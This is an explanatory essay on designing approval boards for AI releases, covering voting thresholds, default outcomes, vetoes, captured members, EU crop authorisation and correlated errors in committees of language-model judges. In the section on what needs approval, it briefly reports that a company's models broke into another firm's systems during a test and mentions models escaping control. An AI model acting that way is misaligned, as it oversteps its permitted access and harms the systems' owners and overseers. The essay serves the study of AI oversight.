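# How to design AI approval boards whose members disagree about aims

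## What an approval body is and how its members can disagree

An approval body is a group whose collective consent a developer or user needs to release an AI system, start using it or keep using it. Medicine has had such bodies for decades. In the United States, researchers who want to test a drug on people need the consent of an institutional review board. At least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific must be present at the board's meetings. The federal rules, in the eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, let the board approve a study, require changes to it or reject it, and suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. Hospital or university officials can still stop research that the board has approved, but they can't let research go ahead without the board's approval.

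An advisory body cannot block a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes committees of outside experts who vote on new drugs, but the agency's leadership makes the final decision, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) covers votes taken from 2010 to 2021. The FDA granted approval after 142 of 147 favourable votes on new drugs, but withheld it after only 40 of 60 unfavourable ones. It therefore followed unfavourable votes less often, which is a weakness if a committee is meant to stop dangerous products. An agency can also choose not to consult a committee. According to the Federation, the share of approved drugs that had gone before one fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. In 2025 the FDA held seven such meetings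 and went against the vote after three of them, as BioSpace reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, though seven meetings are too few to show a trend.

An auditor examines what a developer has done and reports on it, often when the system is already in use. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to check a system from the authority to stop it, and observe that outside evaluators of today's AI systems can examine them and give warnings but cannot stop them. They also distrust committees, where it tends to become unclear who is responsible, and want a named person to be responsible for each decision. A board can partly meet that objection by recording how each member voted.

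Few AI developers have a body that clearly fits the definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' published safety rules, found that only three had board-level risk committees with oversight and that most gave their chief executives wide discretion over release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has explicit authority to halt a release, whereas Anthropic's trust appoints directors and the company's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a model. Some proposals would create stronger bodies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an independent board that makes the final decision on whether a company may use a new system internally, but concedes that the board's power depends on others being unable to overrule or disband it. *Certified Safe* (2024)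 would give the power of approval to a government regulator, partly because developers know much more about their systems than outsiders do.

### A board of five

Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and may not release it without the consent of a five-member board. The members are a company executive, a safety researcher, a director named by the investors, a government security official and a member who speaks for the public interest. They disagree about whether to approve the release, and there are three quite different reasons why they might.

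Two members may disagree because they have seen different evidence about the same fact. Suppose a safety researcher votes against releasing a model because she watched test runs in which it wrote working attack code that its safeguards should have blocked. An executive votes for release because he has read the results of a later round, run after engineers repaired the safeguards, which found no such failures. Both want a release only if the safeguards hold, so they would probably vote alike if they shared their evidence. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points to research on voting about questions of fact, which suggests that a group with varied members is less likely to miss something important.

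Members may also agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Suppose all five accept that the release will help hospitals and small firms repair their systems, but will also let some criminals carry out attacks they could not have managed before. The public-interest member thinks the repairs are worth the added risk. The security official thinks one successful attack on a power grid would outweigh repairs at a great many clinics. Neither more test results nor an appeal to their common purpose will resolve this disagreement. Governments and AI companies both say they serve the public interest, but Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that this apparent consensus hides the lack of any agreement about what the public interest requires. These two members need a fair compromise, such as a release only to hospitals and vetted security firms, or at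 least a voting rule that the loser can accept as fair.

In the remaining case, a member hides their aims. The director named by the investors says that the tests look sound to him and that delay would harm the hospitals. He does not disclose that his fund plans to sell its stake next month and that a launch would raise the price. He is a captured member, meaning that he votes as an outside interest wishes, whatever the evidence. Neither sharing files nor compromising will solve this. The board needs protection against abuse, such as duties to declare interests, rules on when a member must stand aside, and limits on what any one member can do alone.

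Each of these remedies does harm when applied to the wrong kind of disagreement. Pooling information works if members report honestly, but a captured member can use the pool to spread doubt or false comfort. A compromise makes sense between two values, but if the safeguards are broken, releasing to half of the customers still exposes that half to the danger. Discounting whoever stands apart from the rest is sensible against a captured member, but the same rule would discount the safety researcher when only she has seen the failure.

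Members can differ in evidence, values or candour, but an outside observer sees only their votes and stated reasons in each case. The members themselves may not know which kind of disagreement they are having, and one meeting can involve all three. A designer who writes the charter years before the vote knows even less. It is therefore sensible to choose a rule that works tolerably for all three kinds, even if another rule would work better for any one of them.

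An experiment in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) suggests that the common rules do not meet that aim without help. Parties with partly private knowledge voted on edits to a decision model they shared. Under a two-of-three majority, an edit that harmed one party passed because the two it did not affect voted for it. Under unanimity, when the data contained errors, a mistaken party blocked a correct repair in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases. Vetoes also revealed private information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another voted on them, and worked out the other's private limit as 37 when it was 38. The set-up is artificial and the paper proposes a competing acceptance test, so the 32 in 200 is no guide to how often a board of people would fail. But such a board could fail in the same ways, through conflicting interests under majority voting, honest error under unanimity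 and strategic behaviour where members have vetoes.

### The vocabulary of voting rules

Most voting rules for a board like this are versions of one formula. Under a k-of-n rule a proposal passes when at least k of the n members approve it, and k is the approval threshold. A blocking coalition is a group large enough to prevent approval, which takes n − k + 1 members. For the board of five:

| Approvals needed | Members needed to block | Voting patterns that approve, out of 32 |
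|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 31 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 26 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |

Five people can vote yes or no in 32 ways, and the last column counts those that lead to a release. The count falls quickly as the number of yes votes required rises above a simple majority. These counts are not probabilities, because the 32 combinations are not equally likely.

A veto is the power of one member, or one named group, to prevent approval alone. Under a 5 of 5 rule, every member has a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where the controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A charter can also give a veto to one seat. If the board needs three approvals and the security official's must be among them, she can block any release but needs two colleagues to approve one with her. Under this rule, 11 of the 32 possible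 voting patterns lead to approval.

A member is pivotal when her vote changes the outcome, given the others' votes. If approval requires three of five votes, the safety researcher is pivotal only when her four colleagues split evenly, and if it requires all five, she is pivotal only when all four approve.

The effect of a majority rule depends on whether it counts all members or only those present. The American review boards need a majority of members at the meeting and then approval from a majority of those present. On a board of five, two members can therefore give approval if only three attend.

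The default outcome is what happens if the body reaches no decision. One charter might keep the model in the laboratory until three members approve its release; another might release it after thirty days unless three members object. If two members vote in favour, two vote against and one is absent, the model stays in the laboratory under the first charter and is released under the second. The default also affects how members vote, because they compare a proposal with what will happen without it. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), a study in which AI models bargain on behalf of three constituencies, accordingly counts a constituency as gaining from a plan only when the plan gives it more than the default would. A security official who dislikes even a restricted release will vote against it if the alternative is no release, but may well vote for it if the alternative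 is an unrestricted one. The agenda-setter, who decides which proposals come to a vote and in what order, can exploit this.

A board can err in two directions. A false approval lets out a model that the board should have refused, and a false refusal holds back one that it should have approved. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) combines them in a single measure of expected loss:

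loss = share of good proposals refused + κ × share of bad proposals approved

The cost ratio κ (kappa) is the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by the loss from a false approval divided by the loss from a false refusal. If one proposed model in five is bad, the odds are 1 to 4. If a false approval also causes eight times as much loss as a false refusal, κ is ¼ × 8 = 2. Approving a tenth of the bad models then adds twice as much to the expected loss as refusing a tenth of the good ones.

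The formula requires a right answer about which models the board should refuse, and there is one when members differ only in their evidence. If they differ in values, the security official may see a false approval where the public-interest member sees a good decision, and each would use a different κ.

### Social choice and mechanism design

Social choice theorists study how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision. They usually write down properties that a good rule should have, such as choosing an option that everyone prefers or not letting one person dictate the result, and then work out which rules, if any, have them all. The modern field began in the 1950s, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet certain attractive requirements unless one person dictates the result. The choice of rule can change the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give a set of 23 rankings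 of three options from which three well-known methods pick three different winners. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to the whole development of an AI system. The first collective decision it lists is whether anyone should build and deploy the system in a given setting at all.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead to good outcomes even when participants know things the designer does not and use the rules to their own advantage. Suppose that the five members score the model's risk from 0 to 10 and the board releases it if the average is below 5. Honest scores of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 average 4.4, so the board releases the model. If the safety researcher, who gave the 7 and opposes release, writes 10 instead, the average rises to 5 and the board does not release it. A rule is strategy-proof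 when no member can gain by misreporting her preferences. A yes-or-no vote with a fixed threshold is strategy-proof as long as each member knows which outcome she prefers. If she is unsure, and could learn something about the facts from the others' votes, then sincere voting (voting as her own evidence or preference suggests, without regard to how others vote) may no longer serve her best.

### What a designer has to choose

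Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, made an early attempt to set out the choices for AI companies. They divide the task into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and what resources it has. They say a company can bind itself by contract to an external board, but the worst legal consequence of defying the board is liability under that contract. They found only one ethics board with binding power, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation.

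They list the options for voting rules: the size of the majority, who may vote, how much each vote counts, the quorum, abstention and proxies. But they give no method for choosing a threshold. They expect "one person, one vote" to suit most boards, and briefly mention a scheme that lets members express how strongly they feel. They also rightly warn that too high a majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction, but the effect of that bias depends on the default. A high threshold is cautious if a release needs the board's consent, because inaction then blocks it, but reckless if the board must vote to stop a release, because inaction then lets it go ahead.

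Nor do Schuett and colleagues consider members who vote strategically or who want different things. They judge a board by how far it reduces risks from AI, as though its members had already agreed on that aim. They favour a diverse membership, in part because varied perspectives help to uncover unforeseen risks, and this treats disagreement as a matter of evidence. A designer who cannot count on that has a longer run of choices to make, and the early ones limit the later ones:

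1. which decisions need the body's consent, and what happens if it gives no answer;
2. how many approvals to require when members share an aim but can be wrong;
3. what threshold and what vote weights to use when they value outcomes differently;
4. how the rule will affect what members investigate and what they tell one another;
5. who, if anyone, should hold a veto, and within what limits;
6. how to vote when there are more than two options, or when the verdict rests on several separate findings;
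7. whether members should be able to show how strongly they care;
8. how to protect the decision from captured or dishonest members.

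## Deciding what needs approval and what happens without a decision

A model can do harm well before its release, so a charter has to state which stages need the board's consent: training, use by staff, release to a few customers, wider access and continued operation. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but that authority need not extend to the other stages. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and a board that voted only on releases would have had no say in that test. Days later, two members of Congress proposed a law that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models already in operation if the government considers them too dangerous (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

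If everything required consent, the board would have too many requests to handle and too little evidence to judge them. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the US Congress should approve certain government uses of AI in advance. He would exempt testing and development, because an agency cannot describe a system precisely enough to win approval until it has built and tried it. He adds that the law must define testing carefully, or agencies will use the exemption to avoid approval. For a model that is good at finding flaws in software, the exemption should also be limited to tests on isolated machines.

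Approval needs limits because a model approved in March may have changed by September. O'Keefe suggests that an approval should list the changes it permits, such as security fixes, and those it forbids, such as adapting the system to riskier uses. It could also expire on a fixed date, or lapse if the operator breaks a condition. The board of five might approve release to vetted security firms for twelve months and require a new vote after any retraining. An expiry date reverses the default, so the model stops operating unless the board renews its approval.

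The charter must also settle who may submit a proposal. If only the company can, the safety researcher has no way to reopen an approval after something goes wrong, so the charter might let any two members call a vote on suspending it. The company should not be able to resubmit a refused proposal every week until its opponents are away, and requiring new evidence would prevent that.

### Two defaults that look the same

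If every member votes, a designer can make a rule that nothing proceeds until the board approves equivalent to a rule that a release proceeds unless the board objects. Requiring k approvals from n members has the same effect as letting a release go ahead unless n − k + 1 members object, since that is the smallest number who can prevent k approvals. On the board of five, requiring three approvals to release a model would hold back exactly the same models as requiring three objections to block one.

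The two rules can give different results when someone does not vote. If m members abstain and a members approve, the remaining n − m − a object, and under the second rule the release goes ahead as long as a is at least k − m. Each abstention therefore reduces the number of approvals needed by one. With two abstentions on the board of five, one approval is enough, and with three the release needs none.

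Suppose the executive and the investors' director approve, the safety researcher refuses, and the other two abstain. The first column of results below shows the outcome under three wordings that a hurried drafter might think mean the same thing.

| Wording | 2 approve, 1 refuses, 2 abstain | 1 approves, 2 refuse, 2 abstain | Nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release if a majority of votes cast approves | Release | Hold | Hold |
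| Release if a majority of all members approves | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Release unless a majority of all members objects | Release | Release | Release |

American review boards require approval from a majority of the members present. If two of five members approve, one objects and two abstain, the proposal passes only if both abstainers leave the room, because two is a majority of three but not of five. A charter should therefore state whether an abstainer counts as present.

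Even occasional absences can often let the minority win. Suppose three members of a five-person board oppose a release that the other two support, and each member independently misses one vote in five. If the release needs three approvals, it never passes. If blocking it takes three objections, all three opponents must attend, which happens with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. In the other 49% of cases, the release goes ahead despite majority opposition. Likewise, if three members support a release that needs three approvals, absences block it 49% of the time.

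The cost ratio κ helps to choose between these errors. By the loss formula given earlier, releasing every model has a loss of κ and holding every model back has a loss of 1. If the board's silence reveals nothing about the model, holding it back is better whenever κ is above 1. In the earlier example, κ was 2. Holding a model back also does less harm than a final refusal when the board can meet again next week, whereas a company cannot recall a model that others have copied. The opposite default can be better for a model already in use, because hospitals that rely on it might lose more from a shutdown after a missed meeting than from another week of use.

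Members who weigh the harms differently may put κ on different sides of 1, and then they will disagree about the default. They are more likely to agree on a default before they know which model it will affect first.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The EU has long had a default for authorising genetically modified crops when its member states cannot agree, though few governments openly defend it. A company that wants to sell such a crop applies for authorisation, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of the member states. As LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017) explains, the draft passes with a qualified majority, meaning 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Rejecting it also takes a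 qualified majority. According to EUbusiness, if the states reject the draft or reach neither majority, the Commission may take it to an Appeal Committee, where the same states are represented at a higher level. If that committee also fails to reach an opinion, the Commission must follow EFSA's advice, as CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* explains in the case of an insect-resistant maize called 1507.

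In 2017 the states voted on whether farmers could grow maize 1507 and another variety, Bt11. GMWatch, which campaigns against such crops, lists 13 states against, 8 in favour and 7 abstaining. If a majority of votes cast had been enough, the states would have refused both crops. But a decision needed 55% of the 28 states, or 16, and neither side had that many. DW reported that the Commission recorded "no opinion" and would have to decide. The Appeal Committee also reached no decision on three maize varieties for cultivation, according to *GMOs fail to secure support of Member States*, a press release from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament.

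Votes on imports for food and animal feed have had the same result. Agence Europe's *Due to a lack of sufficient majority, experts of Twenty-Eight were unable* describes another "no opinion", on a soybean and a maize, and notes that the rule applies even when most states are against. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission authorises two genetically modified crops* reports that the Commission authorised a maize and a soybean after both committees had failed to reach a majority for or against. Achterberg, a campaigner for the Greens, claims that authorisations never get a qualified majority in favour. She is partisan, but none of the votes described here contradicts her.

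So a procedure that appears to require the states' approval in practice lets a proposal proceed unless a very large majority objects. Abstentions are part of the cause, but a board can also fail to decide when everyone votes, if approval and rejection each need a large majority. If the board of five needed four votes to release a model and four to reject it, 20 of the 32 possible voting patterns would produce no verdict, and the default would apply.

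Falling back on expert advice is a reasonable default if the open question is one of safety, and EFSA had found these crops safe. It is a weak answer to governments that object for other reasons. Achterberg also disputes the safety assessments, arguing that they neglect herbicide residues. When Jean-Claude Juncker became President of the Commission, he promised to review the legislation that obliged it to authorise crops in this way. In 2015 the Commission proposed letting governments ban authorised food and feed in their own countries. National bans suit food and feed better than software, which customers can reach from anywhere. In 2017 the Commission proposed counting only votes for and against in the Appeal Committee and publishing how each government voted.

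Ignoring abstentions would not have settled the vote on maize 1507. The 13 opponents were 62% of the 21 states that took a side, which would have been enough states. But the 8 supporters, including Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, had more inhabitants, so the opponents would still have fallen well short of the required 65% of the population. Publishing the votes seems a more useful reform, because it makes abstaining less comfortable.

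### Advance approval and voluntary review in the United States

O'Keefe's proposal has the opposite default. Congress would name "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and prosecutions, and ban AI from them unless a statute allowed it. To use an AI system in one of these areas, the president would submit a detailed plan with test results and negotiate with Congress, which would then pass an ordinary law permitting only that system. Officials who wilfully ignored the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

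The default puts the burden on the agency, which has the information. An agency that needs approval has a reason to brief Congress early and ask which tests it wants to see. But a divided Congress may approve nothing, however good the system. O'Keefe concedes that gridlock could weaken the state, but replies that automating the executive without such a check would be worse. This is a judgement about κ, and it is defensible for surveillance and prosecution, where abuse is hard to undo. He also limits the damage from gridlock by exempting narrow AI systems and leaving many agencies outside the scheme. He wants Congress to have its own office of AI experts, with separate staff for each party, though better advice will not help if the parties are deadlocked over values.

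The federal government's review of new models is much weaker on paper. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, invites developers to give officials access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, so it gives officials no power to refuse a release. A developer could skip the review, or release a model over their objections, without breaching the order.

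Developers have still acted as if they needed permission. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, the company sent officials a list of customers and received feedback on it, but the criteria were unclear. Government testers then ran further checks, and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that the administration had allowed a general release on 9 July.

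OpenAI said that complying was the best route to wider availability. It had also just seen officials use export-control powers against Anthropic. On 12 June, they ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). Those powers are separate from the review, but a company that has seen officials use them has good reason to treat their requests as orders.

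An informal power of this kind is hard to judge or contest. The White House completed the framework for its reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A policy analyst quoted in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) feared that the order's vagueness would let the government use the policy against companies it was in dispute with. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that federal oversight still rested largely on voluntary measures in December 2026.

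Two proposals would replace the informal power with a written one, and both would let a model go ahead if the government did nothing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, but could deploy without doing so if the government missed its deadline. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's draft bill, under which only the Commerce Department could block a model, and only by persuading a federal judge. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping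 control.

### Signs of a badly chosen default

Who benefits from delay depends on the default outcome. If a release goes ahead when the reviewer misses a deadline, the developer gains by answering questions slowly, so the clock should start only when the file is complete and stop while the reviewer waits for an answer. If a release cannot go ahead without approval, an opponent can keep asking for more tests and never have to defend a refusal. A deadline helps here too, if it forces a recorded vote and does not release the model automatically.

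A second sign is that members leave decisions to someone else. A European government that abstains can tell its voters that it did not approve the crop, while the Commission can say that the rules left it no choice. If a board's minutes show that the default settles a large share of contested cases, the members have in effect handed their power to whoever chose the default.

Attendance records may also show that the losing side does better by staying away. Suppose the board of five needs a quorum of three and then a majority of votes cast to approve a release. Two members support the release, one opposes it and two are ill. If the opponent attends, she completes the quorum and loses by two to one. If she stays at home, there is no quorum and the model is not released. Supporters can use the same tactic if releases go ahead unless the board objects. If the board can object only at a meeting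 of at least four, two supporters can stay away and the release will go ahead even though the other three oppose it.

Counting approvals against the whole membership removes this incentive where the default is to hold. If a release needs three approvals from five members, however many attend, being absent has the same effect as voting no. This also applies to members who are ill, so the charter should allow members to vote remotely or send a named substitute.

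## Choosing how many approvals to require when members can be wrong

Suppose now that all five members share the aim of approving the model if it is safe enough and refusing it otherwise, and that each votes sincerely. They can still misread the evidence, so the designer has to decide how many yes votes to require for a release.

### The screening model

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how many approvals a company should require for an investment project, and their answer carries over to AI releases. In their model, every proposal is either good or bad, and each member is more likely to approve a good one than a bad one. The members' errors are independent. Members report only a yes or a no, because Sah and Stiglitz assume that a group cannot share and process everything its members know.

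If one member approves with probability p, the chance that at least k of n members approve is

A(p) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. The designer works this out once with p_G, the probability of approving a good release, and once with p_B, the probability of approving a bad one. The loss formula given earlier then becomes

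loss = 1 − A(p_G) + κ × A(p_B).

Suppose each of the five members independently approves 80% of good releases and 25% of bad ones. Exactly three members approve 20.48% of good releases, four approve 40.96% and all five approve 32.77%. A rule requiring at least three approvals therefore passes 94.2% of good releases, and by the same calculation it passes 10.4% of bad ones.

| Approvals needed | Good releases approved | Bad releases approved | Loss when κ = 2 | Best rule when κ is between |
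|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 76.3% | 1.53 | 0.001 and 0.016 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.74 | 0.016 and 0.19 |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 0.26 | 0.19 and 2.3 |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 0.29 | 2.3 and 28 |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 28 and 336 |

When κ is 2, as in the earlier example, requiring three approvals is best, but only by a small margin. If a false approval caused ten times as much loss as a false refusal, instead of eight times, κ would be 2.5 and the board should require four.

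The ranges in the last column can be found quickly by comparing how likely a vote is when the release is good with how likely it is when the release is bad. An approval is 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2 times as likely for a good release as for a bad one, and a refusal is 0.2 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.27 times as likely. Three approvals and two refusals are therefore 3.2³ × 0.27² ≈ 2.3 times as likely for a good release, so releasing the model on that vote makes sense only if κ is below 2.3. Each member who switches from no to yes multiplies this ratio by 12, which gives 28 for four approvals and 336 for five. The best threshold is the smallest number of approvals for which the ratio is at least κ.

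Unanimity is rarely the best rule for this board, because it rejects two-thirds of the good models. If one model in five is bad, unanimity is best only when a false approval causes at least 112 times as much loss as a false refusal. Above about 1,300 times, κ exceeds 336 and even five approvals do not justify a release, so the board should refuse every model and there is no reason to convene it. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that some threshold is worth using. A designer who fears catastrophic misuse cannot assume that, and needs better tests or more accurate members, because no stricter threshold is available.

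Some of their results hold well beyond this example. The best threshold rises as bad proposals become more common or more costly. It also rises as a board grows, but by less than one approval for each new member. If members are equally likely to make either kind of error, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as they become more accurate. A board that gets much better tests should therefore reconsider a threshold that it set when the tests were poor. (The literature also calls the two errors Type I and Type II, but Sah and Stiglitz number them one way and later authors the other, so a charter should avoid these terms.)

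Where a rule requires unanimity, members can review a release one after another and stop at the first refusal. On the board of five, this takes an average of 1.3 reviews for a bad release and 3.4 for a good one, instead of five each time. Reviewing in sequence saves expert time but adds delay. Later reviewers may also be less careful if they know that their colleagues have already approved, and their errors would then no longer be independent.

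### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each member of a group is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time in a group of five, 98.0% in a group of nine and 99.96% in a group of 25. Sah (1991) points out that complete reliability would take infinitely many members, at infinite cost. But few boards would need more than 99.96%, so if the theorem's premises held, a designer could fix most problems by adding members.

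Members who are usually right overall can still be usually wrong on some cases. If members are right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 15% of the time. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) quotes work by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, who found that smaller groups can do better than larger ones when most tasks are easy but a few mislead nearly everyone. Suppose members are right 80% of the time on seven releases in ten and 40% of the time on the other three. A majority of five is then right on 75.5% of all releases, a majority of nine on 76.6% and a majority of 25 on 74.6%. Going from nine members to 25 gains little on the easy releases, where a majority of nine is already almost always right, and loses more on the hard ones.

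Independence is the less plausible premise for a board that reviews AI systems. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that the members of many expert panels all judge from the same evidence. The five members may all rely on the company's own test report. If the testers never tried the attack that works, the report will mislead all five in the same way, and adding members who rely on the same report won't correct the error. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a basic tension between the theorem's two premises, competence and independence. On a board like this one, access to the same detailed results makes members more competent but also more likely to be wrong together.

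Suppose instead that on 30% of releases the five members all rely on the same report and vote the same way, so together they approve 80% of the good releases and 25% of the bad ones, as a single member would. On the other 70% they judge independently. The correlation between any two members' votes is then 0.3.

| Approvals needed | Good approved, independent | Bad approved, independent | Good approved, some shared errors | Bad approved, some shared errors |
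|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 89.9% | 14.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 75.6% | 8.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 46.9% | 7.6% |

Unanimity now passes almost eighty times as many bad releases as it did when the errors were independent. Requiring five approvals instead of four stops one more bad release in every hundred, but it also turns away 29 more good ones in every hundred. A unanimous yes is also weaker evidence that a release is good than a vote of four to one. It is only 6 times as likely for a good release as for a bad one, while a four-to-one vote is 28 times as likely, because a split shows that the members were not all repeating the same report. If κ is above about 9, the board would do better to refuse everything than to use any of these thresholds. With independent errors, this was true only when κ was above 336.

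*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, by Haifeng Li and Mo Hai, treats shared errors more generally. In their model each member forms a score for the proposal:

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

The shared part is the same for every member and the private part is different for each. Both vary at random along a bell curve, and ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets how much the members have in common. A member approves if her score falls below a cutoff. As the committee grows, the private parts cancel out, but the shared part does not. If each member is right with probability p, which must be above one half, the error that remains under majority voting, however large the committee, is

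remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For members who are right 80% of the time, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84. If ρ is 0.6, dividing by √0.6 gives 1.09, and 14% of the curve lies below −1.09. Adding an unlimited number of such members would therefore reduce the error rate only from 20%, the rate for one member, to 14%.

In their model, unanimity can also be suspicious if members' errors are more closely linked on bad proposals than on good ones. In one of their nine-member examples, nine approvals are weaker evidence of quality than eight. A chair who sees five quick approvals might therefore ask whether all five rest on the same test, though this is no reason for a charter to penalise agreement.

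### Committees made of AI models

Developers already use panels of language models to check facts, review code and grade other models' answers, and a release board may well rely on such a panel. Researchers can test a panel on thousands of cases and directly measure how often its members make the same mistakes, which nobody has done for a board of people deciding on releases.

Li and Hai asked 28 language models to approve or reject 1,557 items of four kinds: factual claims paired with a piece of evidence, solutions to maths problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite a popular misconception. Half of the maths solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and many of the programs had been altered so that they failed their official tests. Each model voted four times on every item, once on its most predictable setting and three times with some randomness, for 174,384 votes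 in all. Li and Hai used the odd-numbered items to estimate how often each model approved good and bad items and how closely the models' errors were linked. They then chose approval thresholds for committees of three to nine members and measured the losses on the even-numbered items, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

With losses multiplied by 100, refusing everything would score 100, and simple majority voting scored 60.25. Choosing the threshold to suit κ, while still treating errors as independent, lowered the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for shared errors lowered it to 50.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 2.33 for this last improvement. A designer who ignored the votes, approving everything when κ was below 1 and refusing everything otherwise, would have scored 75.

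So about four-fifths of the improvement over majority voting came from taking account of how harmful each kind of error is. A designer who cannot measure shared errors can therefore still get most of the improvement. This may not hold where false approvals are very harmful, because the study stopped at κ = 4. In the board of five with some shared errors, a designer who assumed independence at κ = 10 would require four approvals and expect a loss of 0.42. The real loss would be 1.10, which is worse than refusing everything.

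Asking the same model again barely helped. Repeated runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average, before multiplying by 100. For freely downloadable models from different families, the correlation ρ averaged about 0.6, the value used above. Expanding a committee from 3 models to 25 lowered the loss on three of the tasks but raised it slightly on the maths problems, where many of the smaller models did little better than guess. Adding members does harm when Condorcet's assumption that members are competent fails, as it did on those problems.

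The study has clear limits as a guide to release boards. Its items had known answers, whereas a release decision draws on months of test results, and if the board refuses, nobody may ever learn whether it was right. The items used for testing came from the same four benchmarks as those used for estimation. No people took part, and the models did not confer. About 77% of the estimated correlation tables were mathematically impossible until Li and Hai adjusted them, so the general pattern is more credible than the exact values.

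Other work has found the same pattern with other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, on items that 100 people had each labelled. He converts the average correlation r between the models' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of independent votes is 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel never did meaningfully better than its best single member, and on two of the three sets of sentences it did clearly worse. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, apart from one unstable method, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. One of them gave more weight to the more accurate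 models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that this rule is best when errors are independent but may not be when they aren't.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. This comparison favours people because he drew the human labels at random from the pool for each item, so his estimate misses any tendency for particular people to be wrong together. The annotators also did not meet and persuade one another.

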